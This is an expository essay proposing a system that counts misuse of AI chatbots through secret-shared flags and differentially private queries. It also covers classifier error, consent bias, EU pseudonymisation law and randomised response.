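# Monitoring AI chat logs for misuse trends through a differentially private query interface over secret-shared data

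## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Companies that run AI chatbots keep logs of what people write to them, and people who use a chatbot for fraud, hacking or propaganda leave traces in those logs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began publishing such cases in February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by the time Gizmodo published *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. One was an organised crime network, reportedly based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to streamline its work. Another, a Russian influence operation, had ChatGPT write prompts for video-generating models. Investigators find such cases one at a time, and the company cannot tell from the number of cases whether fraud is becoming more common among its users as a whole, because the number may rise only because investigators worked harder.

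A provider could settle the question by having staff read a large sample of conversations every week, but the logs that contain evidence of fraud also contain details of people's illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The company tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. The contractors see no usernames, but Constantin (2026) added in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes shows where in the world the person may live. OpenAI also relies on human reviewers, alongside automated systems, to catch misuse, according to Gizmodo. Conversations can also leak without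 human review. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), an audit of 42 chatbot websites, found that 21 passed conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine passed on users' prompts word for word.

### From a conversation to a noisy count

The proposed system would let a provider follow misuse over time without anyone opening a stored conversation. After a user talks to the chatbot, an automatic classifier sets a misuse flag, a yes-or-no label for whether that user's conversations fall in a category of misuse such as fraud. Software splits the flag into random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends one to each of several computing parties, the organisations or machines that hold shares and run the computation. An analyst can reach the stored records only through the query interface, which accepts only permitted questions. The computing parties work out the answer together without any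 of them seeing a flag, and add random noise to it before releasing it. The analyst compares the resulting noisy count with last week's to judge whether misuse is rising.

The system protects the steps from the flag to the published figure, so that measuring a trend does not give people another reason to read chats. Outside those steps, the chatbot still has to process the conversation in plain text to answer it, and the classifier has to do the same to label it. The provider may also keep the original logs for as long as its retention rules require.

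Google already runs systems closely related to this design. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe one in which phones upload encrypted data, a language model labels it inside a sealed-off processor, and only noisy counts come out. Among other things, it produces a breakdown by topic of transcripts from Google's Recorder app. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports what people ask of Nano Banana, Google's image generator, although the researchers could not view individual images or conversations. Their software grouped the conversations into clusters, much as Anthropic's earlier tool Clio does, but with a mathematical limit on what the published summaries can reveal about any single conversation. Both projects study what people do with AI in general. Counting misuse is a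 narrower task, since the provider starts with a category and wants one number per week.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users, and 2,000 of them (one in 5,000) use it for fraud in a given week. Assume for now that the classifier makes no mistakes and that each user counts once per week, however many conversations they have. The true answer to the question "how many users were flagged for fraud this week?" is then 2,000. The task is to give the analyst approximately this number without revealing whether any particular person was flagged.

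### Differential privacy

The older way to protect people in a dataset is to delete their names and other identifying details. It fails because almost any detail can identify someone when combined with others. Near and Darais (2023) recall the best-known demonstration in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which NIST, the US standards institute, released as a draft and replaced with a final version in March 2025. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a database without names by matching gender, zip code and birth date against the public voter roll. Sweeney found that those three facts single out 87% of the US population, and a few pages of chat usually contain many more facts than that.

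Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, does not try to sort identifying details from harmless ones. It is a condition on the procedure that turns data into answers. Take two versions of the data, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in what one person contributed. Let $M$ be the procedure, which must involve some randomness, and let $S$ be any set of answers it might give. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every such set,

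$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The bound applies in both directions because the two versions are interchangeable. Any result the analyst sees would have been almost as likely if this one person's data had been different or absent.

Epsilon (ε) sets how much difference "almost" allows. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1, and it limits how far an answer can shift an observer's odds on a claim about one user. If an observer knows every user's flag except Alice's and thinks she is as likely to have been flagged as not, one answer at ε = 1 can raise that probability from 50% to at most 73%. An observer who starts from the base rate of 0.02% can get to about 0.054%. Near and Darais call ε ≤ 1 a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. Many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20,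 but experiments have shown that values near the top of that range do not always give meaningful protection.

Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure, and it has to be tiny. A procedure that picks each user with probability δ and publishes that user's whole record satisfies the inequality, even with ε = 0. With 10 million users and a δ of one in 10 million, it would expose one person per run on average. Designers therefore choose a δ well below one divided by the number of users, or set it to zero, which is called pure differential privacy.

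The privacy losses from several answers add up. If an analyst asks ten questions about the same people at ε = 0.1 each, the combined guarantee is ε = 1. The privacy budget is the total ε that a provider will allow. In *Combining Differential Privacy and Secure Multiparty Computation*, Pettai and Laud describe the rule that a system accepts a query only if its ε fits within the remaining budget. Without this rule, an analyst could remove most of the noise by asking the same question a hundred times and averaging the answers.

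Differential privacy has two limits that follow from its definition. First, it does not stop anyone from drawing conclusions about a person from facts about a group. If the counts show that fraud is common among accounts of a certain type, observers will think worse of everyone who has such an account, including people whose data the system never held. Second, nobody can confirm the guarantee by inspecting an answer, since a sound procedure and a broken one can both return a count of 2,001. The UN (2023) stresses in its handbook on privacy-preserving computation that differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, not of its output.

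### One count with Laplace noise

The standard way to make a count private is to add a random number to it. The required size of that number depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the true answer. The count of flagged users has a sensitivity of 1, since changing one user's flag moves the total from 2,000 to either 1,999 or 2,001.

The random number comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its density at a point $y$ is $e^{-|y|/\lambda}/(2\lambda)$, where the scale $\lambda$ sets the width. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) sets the scale to the sensitivity divided by ε, so a sensitivity of 1 and ε = 1 give a scale of 1. The variance is $2\lambda^2$, so at this scale the standard deviation, the typical size of the error, is $\sqrt{2}$, or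 about 1.4.

If the noise drawn is +1.3, the analyst reads 2,001.3. If Alice was one of the 2,000, the density of that answer was $e^{-1.3}/2$, or about 0.136. If she had not been flagged, the true count would have been 1,999, the same answer would have required noise of +2.3, and its density would have been $e^{-2.3}/2$, or about 0.050. The ratio of the two densities is $e$, about 2.72, which is the maximum the definition allows at ε = 1. For an answer of 1,999.5 the ratio is 1, and the analyst learns nothing about Alice. The ratio never exceeds $e$ for any answer, because moving the centre of the curve by one changes its height at any point by at most that factor.

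An error of 1.4 on a count of 2,000 is 0.07%, so the analyst loses very little accuracy. The chance that the noise exceeds $k$ times the scale is $e^{-k}$, so the chance that the published figure is off by more than 5 is below 1%. A provider that wants stronger protection can set ε = 0.1, which raises the standard deviation to about 14, still under 1% of the count. The same amount of noise hides one person among 10,000 or among 10 million, which makes the method attractive to a company with a very large user base, at least while it asks few questions and the counts are in the thousands.

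### Secret sharing

All this assumes that one party holds the 10 million flags, adds them up and draws the noise. Secret sharing removes the need for any single holder by splitting each value into random-looking pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined.

The simplest version uses addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. The numbers run from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0, so 101 counts as 1. To share a flag of 1 among three computing parties, the software picks two numbers at random, say 38 and 91, and chooses the third so that all three add up to 1. Here the third is 72, because 38 + 91 + 72 = 201, which counts as 1. Each party gets one of the numbers. If a second user also has a flag of 1, the software splits that flag into new random shares, and each party adds the two numbers it holds.

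| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user's flag | 38 | 91 | 72 | 201, counts as 1 |
| Second user's flag | 64 | 20 | 17 | 101, counts as 1 |
| Each party's own total | 2 | 11 | 89 | 102, counts as 2 |

The last row adds up to 2, the correct number of flagged users, though no party has seen a flag or sent a message to another before that final step. Even if two parties pool their shares, they learn nothing about any single flag. Parties A and B together know that the first user's shares include 38 and 91. Party C holds 72 if the flag is 1 and 71 if it is 0. The software chose 38 and 91 at random, so A and B were equally likely to see those numbers in either case. A faster computer would not help them, because the protection does not depend on a problem being hard to solve.

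A real system would use a much larger clock, because the total has to fit on it. A 32-bit number allows about four billion positions, which is more than enough to count 10 million flags. Other schemes let fewer than all of the parties recover the value, so the data survive if one party's machine breaks down.

### Computing together

A question such as "how many users were flagged for both fraud and hacking?" needs multiplication, which is harder than addition because the parties have to exchange messages. Multi-party computation (MPC) refers to protocols that let several parties compute a result from shares without any of them seeing the data. According to Beimel and colleagues, taking part in such a protocol must be equivalent to giving the inputs to a perfectly trustworthy outsider who computes and announces the result and reveals nothing else. This must hold for every group of colluding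 parties up to an agreed size.

Protocols differ in how much bad behaviour they can withstand. Semi-honest security holds even if parties try to infer more from everything they receive, but only if they all follow the rules. Malicious security holds even if corrupted parties break the rules. The clock-face example has only semi-honest security. If party C reports 19 instead of its true total of 89, the published sum becomes 32, and no one can detect the false report from the arithmetic. A company that wanted to hide or invent a surge in fraud would need to control just one party. Malicious security requires extra computation and messages, and whether a deployment needs it depends on who the parties are and what they stand to gain.

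Trusted hardware is another way to keep data from the people who run the computers. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe it as a protected part of the processor and memory where a program can decrypt data and work on it in plain text while the rest of the machine cannot access the data. The hardware can also give outsiders an attestation, a cryptographic fingerprint that proves exactly which software is running inside. In the system that Cheu and colleagues built, a phone uploads data only after checking that a public register contains the fingerprint of the software managing the encryption keys, along with the rules for how servers may process the data.

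The weakness of trusted hardware is side channels, through which information can escape despite the isolation. The length of an encrypted message, the time a program takes and its pattern of memory reads can all reveal something about the data. Researchers regularly discover new side channels, and Cheu and colleagues state that their system does not yet protect against them. They also have to assume that the chip maker is independent of the company running the service and does not collude with it. Gascón and Raykova describe Google's response, a newer system that combines a cryptographic protocol with the hardware so that no individual's raw data appears in a server's memory, even in the protected part. Its first user is SafetyCore, the Android service behind on-device safety features, whose developers want to know how often their classifiers catch real threats.

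For misuse monitoring, trusted hardware is best suited to classifying the chats, which is the step secret sharing handles worst because running a large language model on shares is very slow. A provider could run the classifier inside trusted hardware, where its own engineers cannot observe the computation, and secret-share only the resulting flags. It could also count the flags there and drop secret sharing altogether, if it is willing to rely entirely on the chip's security.

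### Why neither half is enough alone

MPC protects the inputs to a computation, so nobody learns anything from it beyond the result. Differential privacy limits how much that result reveals about any one person.

MPC alone does not prevent query results from revealing information about individuals. An analyst might ask how many users were flagged for fraud and get 2,000, then ask for the same count without users in Iceland who opened their account on 3 March and get 1,999. If the analyst knows that only one person fits that description, the two totals reveal that person's flag, even though the parties computed correctly, none of them saw the flag, and every share stayed secret. Beimel and colleagues make the general point that if a function reveals individual information, no implementation of it can preserve privacy, however secure. Pettai and Laud cite a study that protected its data throughout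 the computation, yet the tax office, which supplied some of the data, still worried about leaks through the results.

Adding noise at ε = 1 to each answer stops the trick from working. The error in each count has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 2, twice the difference the analyst is looking for.

In its most accurate form, differential privacy alone has the opposite gap. One trusted body collects everyone's data, computes the exact total and adds noise before publishing it. The noise protects the published figure, but the body still holds all 10 million flags with names attached. An employee can look at them, a court can demand them and a thief can copy them. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data completely nullifies the guarantee. Users could remove the need for a trusted body by adding noise to their own records before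 handing them over, but the total would be far less accurate.

Combining the two closes both gaps. Beimel and colleagues describe the natural way to do this, which is to decide first what to compute, a differentially private version of the desired statistic, and then how to compute it without a trusted body. They asked whether a protocol designed to settle both at once would do better. For a count over $n$ people who each hold their own yes-or-no value, they found that such a protocol can save a lot of communication if an error of around $\sqrt{n}$ is acceptable. It has no benefit if the count must be more accurate than that and the protocol may take only a fixed number of rounds. In the running example, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 3,160, more than the 2,000 users the analyst is trying to count. The two-step approach is therefore the right one for counting a rare kind of misuse in a large population.

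Combining differential privacy with secret sharing is practical on at least a modest scale. Pettai and Laud built a prototype on Sharemind, an MPC system with three computing parties, and used it to compute counts, averages, medians and correlations with and without differential privacy. Computing on shares was considerably slower than computing on open data, but adding noise and tracking the privacy budget took little enough extra time that the system remained usable. Sharemind provides semi-honest security as long as no more than one of the three parties is corrupt. A similar condition applies to any store of secret-shared flags. If enough parties pool their shares, they can rebuild every flag, and the noise on the published counts does not prevent this.

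## Choosing whose conversations are included and what is counted

The provider must first decide whose logs to include in the weekly count. It can include every user or only those who consent. It could also pseudonymise the logs by replacing each account name with a random code, then let analysts work directly on the text. This does little to protect people whose own words identify them, although it seems to need neither permission nor cryptography.

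### Removing names from chat text

The best public evidence comes from WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its makers gave people free access to the models in exchange for permission to share the chats, and used software to remove personal identifiers. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a second detector over samples of the cleaned text and still found identifiers in more than 70% of queries. That figure overstates the leak, because many of the names may belong to characters in stories. More tellingly, almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject that such detectors do not look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, a question that contains no name for a filter to remove.

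Text also reveals facts that its author never states. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers deleted every explicit self-description and filtered out named people, places and organisations. A language model could still infer users' country of residence with an F1 score of 0.86 and their gender with one of 0.76. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model's guesses are usually right and it misses few cases.) The guesses settled within the first 5% of a user's messages.

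Even when a record gives a person's country and not their name, AI agents that can search the web can sometimes work out who the person is. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities, so the search may have missed others. Wen and Li therefore wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five strongest model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of these people. Masking named entities helped little. In a sample of interviews where attackers had already identified the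 person, at least one attacker could still do so after masking in 85.3% of cases.

These people all had public web pages, so the rate for ordinary chatbot users should be lower. In the closest test on real chatbot logs, reported in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an agent working on masked ChatGPT conversations correctly named one member of a group of at most 12 people. This proves that it can happen, but the test is too small to show much about how often. Still, a rate of 1% would expose 100,000 of the 10 million users in the running example. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, conclude that stripping identifiers from prompts provides no rigorous guarantee and can mislead users into feeling safe.

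### Pseudonymised data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data, and whether it covers pseudonymised data can depend on who holds them.

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español and passed some of them, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told these people about the transfer. The Court ruled that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every holder. A comment may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic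 way to find out who wrote it. But the Court judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's position at the time of collection, so the duty applied even if Deloitte could not identify the commenters.

A chatbot provider is in the SRB's position. It runs the accounts, so coded logs remain personal data for it, and it has to tell users who will receive data about them. Whether the computing parties also handle personal data depends on whether they work on the provider's behalf. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed such arrangements in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July 2026. Under the draft, a company that processes data on another's behalf must look at them from the other's perspective. A computing party that the provider hires therefore handles personal data, even though its shares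 look like random numbers. An independent organisation with its own purposes would be judged by what it could find out itself, including by combining its data with what others hold. A contract that forbids the parties to pool their shares would help, but the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one, and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures.

The draft also warns that totals can be personal data, because comparing two of them can expose one person, as in the example of the user in Iceland. To test whether a conclusion about someone depends on that person's data, the EDPB suggests drawing it once with the person's record in the original dataset and once without. If the conclusion is the same, it rests on knowledge about people in general. Differential privacy makes nearly the same comparison, so a provider that adds enough noise has a good argument that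 its weekly counts are anonymous, although the flags behind those counts are not.

The law may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced member states' common position on 21 October 2026. The next day, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that this position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation, and that talks could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position. In September, Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026) described an earlier draft, under which pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.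 Even that wording would help only outside recipients, since the provider can identify its users.

### Storing flags instead of text

The design avoids most of these problems by keeping text out of the store. For each user and week, the store holds a short row of ones and zeros, with one misuse flag for each category that the provider listed in advance. If the categories are fraud, hacking and influence operations, a user who ran a scam that week contributes 1, 0, 0. Software can split such a row into shares of a few bytes. Each entry can only be 0 or 1, so the designer knows the sensitivity of every count before anyone asks for it. However, an analyst cannot later count something that had no flag. Free-text summaries could help with that, but they would bring back many of the risks of chat text.

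Adding fields such as country, language and the month the user joined helps analysts see where a rise in misuse comes from, but each field makes a row easier to single out. With 100 countries, 20 languages and 36 joining months, there are 72,000 combinations, and a user from a small country with an unusual language may be the only person in one of them. A designer should add a field only if someone can name the decision that depends on it.

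The classifier needs the plain text, so the obvious place to run it is on the provider's servers alongside the chatbot, perhaps inside trusted hardware. Running it on users' phones would add little privacy, because the conversation is still sent to the chatbot. It would also give fraudsters a copy of the classifier to practise against and let them control the flag it reports.

The machine that produces the flag, wherever it runs, should split the flag into shares, send them out and delete the original. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) cites an Anthropic policy for prompts that safety classifiers flag. Under it, the company keeps the conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A provider with such a policy would hold two sets of flags, and secret sharing would protect only the set it uses for counting.

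### One contribution per user per week

Differential privacy hides "one person's data", and the designer has to define what that covers by choosing a unit of privacy. For the weekly fraud count, a sensible unit is one user's data from one week. A flagged user then adds 1 to the count, whether the classifier flagged one conversation or 300. The provider's server applies this cap before it secret-shares the flag, by checking all of the account's results for the week and sending one row. This keeps the count's sensitivity at 1, so the noise can stay as small as before.

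If the designer instead counts flagged conversations and leaves the noise unchanged, the guarantee at ε = 1 covers only one conversation. A user with $k$ flagged conversations can shift the total by $k$, so their guarantee weakens to $k\varepsilon$. With five conversations, an observer's odds can change by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, which is enough to go from 50% to 99.3% certainty. A user with 300 has almost no protection, because leaving them out lowers the count by 300 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. The provider could truthfully advertise "ε = 1" under either design, so a reviewer should ask whether the guarantee covers a user or a conversation before interpreting ε.

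Adding more noise to the conversation count would protect every user only if the number of conversations counted per user were also capped. Protecting a user with up to 300 flagged conversations at ε = 1 requires Laplace noise with a scale of 300, which has a standard deviation of about 424. Without a cap, no amount of noise is enough, because nobody knows how active the heaviest user will be next week.

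Counting conversations rather than users also lets a few very active users skew the figure. In a random sample of WildChat conversations, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that writing stories was the most common task. When they took only one conversation per IP address, requests for explanations were most common, because a few very active users had produced many of the stories. A fraud count could be skewed in the same way. If 2,000 fraudsters have three flagged conversations each, the total is 6,000, and one newcomer who automates 6,000 more would double it.

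Counting each user at most once hides how active each misuser is, so the count doesn't change when a gang scales up without opening new accounts. The provider could also publish the number of flagged conversations, counting at most 20 per user. This total has a sensitivity of 20, so at ε = 1 its noise has a standard deviation of about 28, which is tolerable on a total of several thousand. Publishing it uses up more of the privacy budget, though, and it doesn't measure a user's activity beyond the twentieth flagged conversation.

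The cap applies within one week, so a user the classifier flags every week for a year contributes 52 times, and 52 answers at ε = 1 add up to ε = 52. The user-week guarantee therefore hides what a person did in a given week much better than it hides a habit. A longer unit, such as everything a user ever wrote, would protect the habit too, but the provider would then have to fit all its weekly answers into a single privacy budget.

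An account is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. WildChat required no accounts, so researchers have to guess which conversations belong together. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) treats conversations that share a scrambled internet address and two technical details of the browser as one user's, and notes that one person can appear under several identities. This can only make the attack look weaker in a study of re-identification, but it weakens the protection in a differentially private count, because a person with three identities can contribute three times and gets ε = 3 where the provider promised ε = 1. Logins identify users more reliably. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) calls user identification in WildChat far less reliable than in logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which combine logins with browser cookies. Logins still don't solve the problem,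 because fraudsters in particular have reasons to open many accounts, and a whole company may share one.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* also found huge spikes in WildChat's daily numbers of conversations and IP addresses late in the period, and excluded data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this non-conversational activity. A burst of automated sign-ups could similarly raise a fraud count even if people's behavior hasn't changed. The provider should therefore track the number of active accounts as well as flagged ones.

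### Flags from an imperfect classifier

The example has so far assumed that the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that in a given week it catches 90% of the users who commit fraud and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which are fairly generous rates. It then flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudsters and 9,998 of the other 9,998,000 users. Only about 15% of the roughly 11,800 flagged users are fraudsters.

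This happens because fraud is rare. Even a false-flag rate of one in 1,000 is five times the rate of fraud, which is one in 5,000. The result is also a reason to treat the stored flags as sensitive, since they mark about 10,000 innocent people as fraudsters.

If the provider knows both error rates, it can work back to the number of fraudsters. With $N$ users, a catch rate $t$ and a false-flag rate $f$, the estimate from a count $C$ is

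$$\frac{C-fN}{t-f}.$$

Here the estimate is (11,798 − 10,000) / 0.899, or 2,000. The formula uses only the published count and figures the provider already has, so it causes no additional privacy loss. But the estimate is very sensitive to $f$. If the true false-flag rate is 0.11% and the provider still assumes 0.1%, the classifier produces about 1,000 more flags and the estimate rises to 3,100. An error of one hundredth of a percentage point therefore increases the estimate by more than half. The Laplace noise, with its standard deviation of 1.4, is trivial by comparison. Since rates can drift over time, the provider has to keep remeasuring them.

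Measuring the classifier's error rates takes human judgment. To know a false-flag rate of 0.1% to within about a tenth of its value, reviewers would need to find around 100 false flags, which means checking about 100,000 ordinary users. Reviewing only flagged users takes much less work. A random sample of 400 of them would put the share of true flags at 15%, give or take about two percentage points, and the number of true flags at 1,800, give or take about 200. Both methods require people to read chats, which the system was supposed to avoid. The provider can limit the reading to small samples or to users who agree to it, but it cannot validate a classifier on real conversations unless people read some of them.

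The phrase "0.1% of others" is also easy to misread, because it refers to users per week, not conversations. The cap reduces a user's week of conversations to one flag, and the simplest rule sets the flag if the classifier marks any of them as suspicious. If the classifier is wrong about 0.1% of conversations and an ordinary user has 20 a week, the chance of at least one mistake is $1-0.999^{20}$, or about 2%. That would mean roughly 198,000 false flags instead of 10,000. A user with 300 innocent conversations would have a 26% chance of a false flag. To keep the weekly rate at 0.1% for users with 20 conversations, the classifier can be wrong about only one conversation in 20,000, assuming that its mistakes are independent. The designer can relax this requirement by setting the flag only after two or more suspicious conversations, or by using the classifier on the week as a whole, but both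 changes would miss some fraudsters who need only one conversation. Whatever the rule, the designer should state error rates per user per week, because the system counts each user's weekly flag.

### What consent does to the count

Including only people who agree seems the most respectful option, but fraudsters have more reason than most to refuse. Suppose 40% of ordinary users consent but only 5% of fraudsters do. The data then include 100 of the 2,000 fraudsters, and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also raises about 4,000 false flags among the just under 4 million ordinary users who consent, so only one flag in 45 is now correct.

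The effect is worse on the trend than on the level. The table compares what happens when the number of fraudsters doubles to 4,000, and adds a 40% sample of users that the provider draws at random.

| Whose flags enter the count | True flags | False flags | Total | Total if fraud doubles | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,800 | 10,000 | 11,800 | 13,600 | 15% |
| Random 40% of users | 720 | 4,000 | 4,720 | 5,440 | 15% |
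| Consenting users | 90 | 4,000 | 4,090 | 4,180 | 2% |

If the classifier's mistakes fall on users independently, a weekly total of 4,000 false flags typically varies by about 63 through chance alone. A doubling of fraud adds 90 flags among consenting users, so an analyst could easily miss it. Among all users it adds 1,800, while the typical chance variation is about 100. The random sample has as many false flags as the consenting group and still shows the full 15% increase, so the signal is weaker among consenting users because of which users are missing, not how many.

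Correcting for classifier errors does not fix the undercount caused by fraudsters refusing consent. The correction accurately estimates 100 fraudsters among the about 4 million people who consented, or one in 40,000, but the true rate in the whole population is one in 5,000. To estimate that rate from the consenting group, the provider would need to know that fraudsters consent at an eighth of the ordinary rate, and it could learn that only by looking for fraud among the people who refused. If the ratio stayed constant, the provider could in principle still measure the trend. But if fraud doubles while fraudsters' consent rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, perhaps after a news story about the monitoring, the number of true flags stays at 90.

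A provider could reduce the problem by counting users' chats unless they opt out, which would keep far more users in the data. According to Mireshghallah and Li, all the major providers already handled training this way by September 2025. But even with a low opt-out rate, fraudsters could be missing from the data. They make up 0.02% of users, so if one user in 5,000 opted out, that group could in theory include every fraudster on the service.

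Offering something in return for consent can bias the count in the opposite direction. WildChat's users received free access to the models, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some may have been drawn by the chance to do disallowed things without risking a ban from OpenAI. Misuse would then be more common among people who consented than among chatbot users in general. A provider that rewards consent may therefore not know whether its count is too high or too low.

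Differential privacy should give users less reason to refuse consent, and explaining it honestly might raise consent rates across all groups. But the explanation seems unlikely to persuade fraudsters as readily as other users, since they would have to trust the company they are abusing. Requiring consent to use the service removes the selection among users who stay, but only because they can't refuse and keep chatting, so the requirement is closer to notifying them than giving them a choice.

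A provider can't guarantee a fair count of misuse if each user decides whether to be included. The count would be fair only if misusers and other users consented at the same rate, which the provider could not check from the consenting users' data. A provider that wants a reliable trend should include everyone, or a random sample that it draws itself, and tell users that it does so. In the EU it would then need a legal basis other than consent. The EDPB's draft mentions "legitimate interest", which requires weighing the company's purpose against the effect on users. Under the draft, anonymising data at once and deleting the originals counts in the company's favour, though this would help a provider less if it keeps its chat logs for other purposes. The provider would also need a separate exemption for details of health or religion in the logs.

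Monitoring without consent would have precedent. Mireshghallah and Li found that all the major providers already reserve the right to keep data for security reasons even when users delete their chats. Counting noisy flags is much less intrusive than keeping that data.

Consent is still useful for measuring how often the classifier flags innocent conversations. Although the 4 million ordinary users who consent are of little use for counting fraud, they supply many innocent conversations, and the provider can ask some of them for further permission to let a reviewer read their chats. The measured false-flag rate applies to everyone else only if users who decline have much the same kinds of conversations as users who consent. This is a weaker assumption than a consent-based fraud count would need, but it may fail for users who decline because they discuss money or legal trouble, the subjects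 most likely to confuse a fraud classifier.

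## Choosing where the noise is added

The provider's server now produces a weekly misuse flag for each user in each category. The designer must still decide where to add the noise that differential privacy requires. That choice determines whom users must trust with their true flags, and it can change the typical error in the weekly count by a factor of about 2,000.

In the central model, one organisation collects the true flags, counts them and adds noise once, to the total. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a Google system of this type. It groups a provider's conversations, extracts keywords and has a language model summarise the keywords. The whole process has a differential privacy guarantee, but anyone with access to the stored conversations can still read them.

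In the local model, software adds noise to each user's flag before sending it, so the collector never receives the original. A thief who copies the whole database gets only noisy records. This approach is most appealing when the data originate on the user's device. With a cloud chatbot, local noise can protect only the flag, and only after the server has classified the conversation and deleted the original result.

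### Randomised response

The usual local method is randomised response, which predates differential privacy by four decades. Survey researchers developed it in the 1960s for questions that people might not want to answer truthfully. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) explains it with a question about membership of the Communist party. Each person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip.

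A party member then says yes with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. Nobody can conclude much from one person's yes, because the coins may have produced it. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so the method has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If a fraction $Y$ of people say yes, the researcher can still estimate the share of members as $2(Y-0.25)$.

For other values of ε, software replaces the fair coins with a biased one. It reports the true flag with probability $p$ and the opposite with probability $q$, where

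$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},\qquad q=\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

The ratio of $p$ to $q$ is $e^{\varepsilon}$, the largest that the definition of differential privacy allows. At ε = 1, the software reports the true answer 73.1% of the time and a false one 26.9% of the time.

Suppose the classifier flagged $T$ of $n$ users. The expected number of yes reports is $pT+q(n-T)$, which equals $qn+(p-q)T$. If the analyst receives $C$ yes reports, the estimate of $T$ is therefore

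$$\hat T=\frac{C-qn}{p-q}.$$

This is the same formula that corrected the count for classifier errors, with $p$ as the catch rate and $q$ as the false-flag rate. Randomised response works like a very inaccurate classifier whose error rates the provider knows exactly.

In the running example, the classifier flags about 11,800 of 10 million users. At ε = 1, the analyst should expect 2,694,867 yes reports, compared with 2,689,414 if the classifier had flagged nobody, a difference of only 5,453.

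Chance variation in the lies easily hides a difference of that size. Each report has a variance of $pq$, whichever flag it started from, so $n$ independent reports have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{npq}$, here about 1,400. Dividing by $p-q$ to get back to users gives the error of the estimate:

$$\frac{\sqrt{npq}}{p-q}=\sqrt{n}\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

For 10 million users at ε = 1 this is about 3,000. The central model's error at the same ε is 1.4.

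If the number of fraudsters doubles from 2,000 to 4,000, the number of flags rises by 1,800. In the central model, an analyst comparing two weekly counts faces noise of about 2 in the difference. The classifier's false flags vary more, by about 100 a week, but the rise is still clear. In the local model, the noise in the difference is about 4,300, so the estimate would fall about a third of the time in the week that fraud doubled. Fraud would have to increase nearly sixfold for the expected rise to reach twice the noise. The analyst could instead average the weekly estimates, but would need about 23 weeks on each side of the change for a doubling to reach twice the noise.

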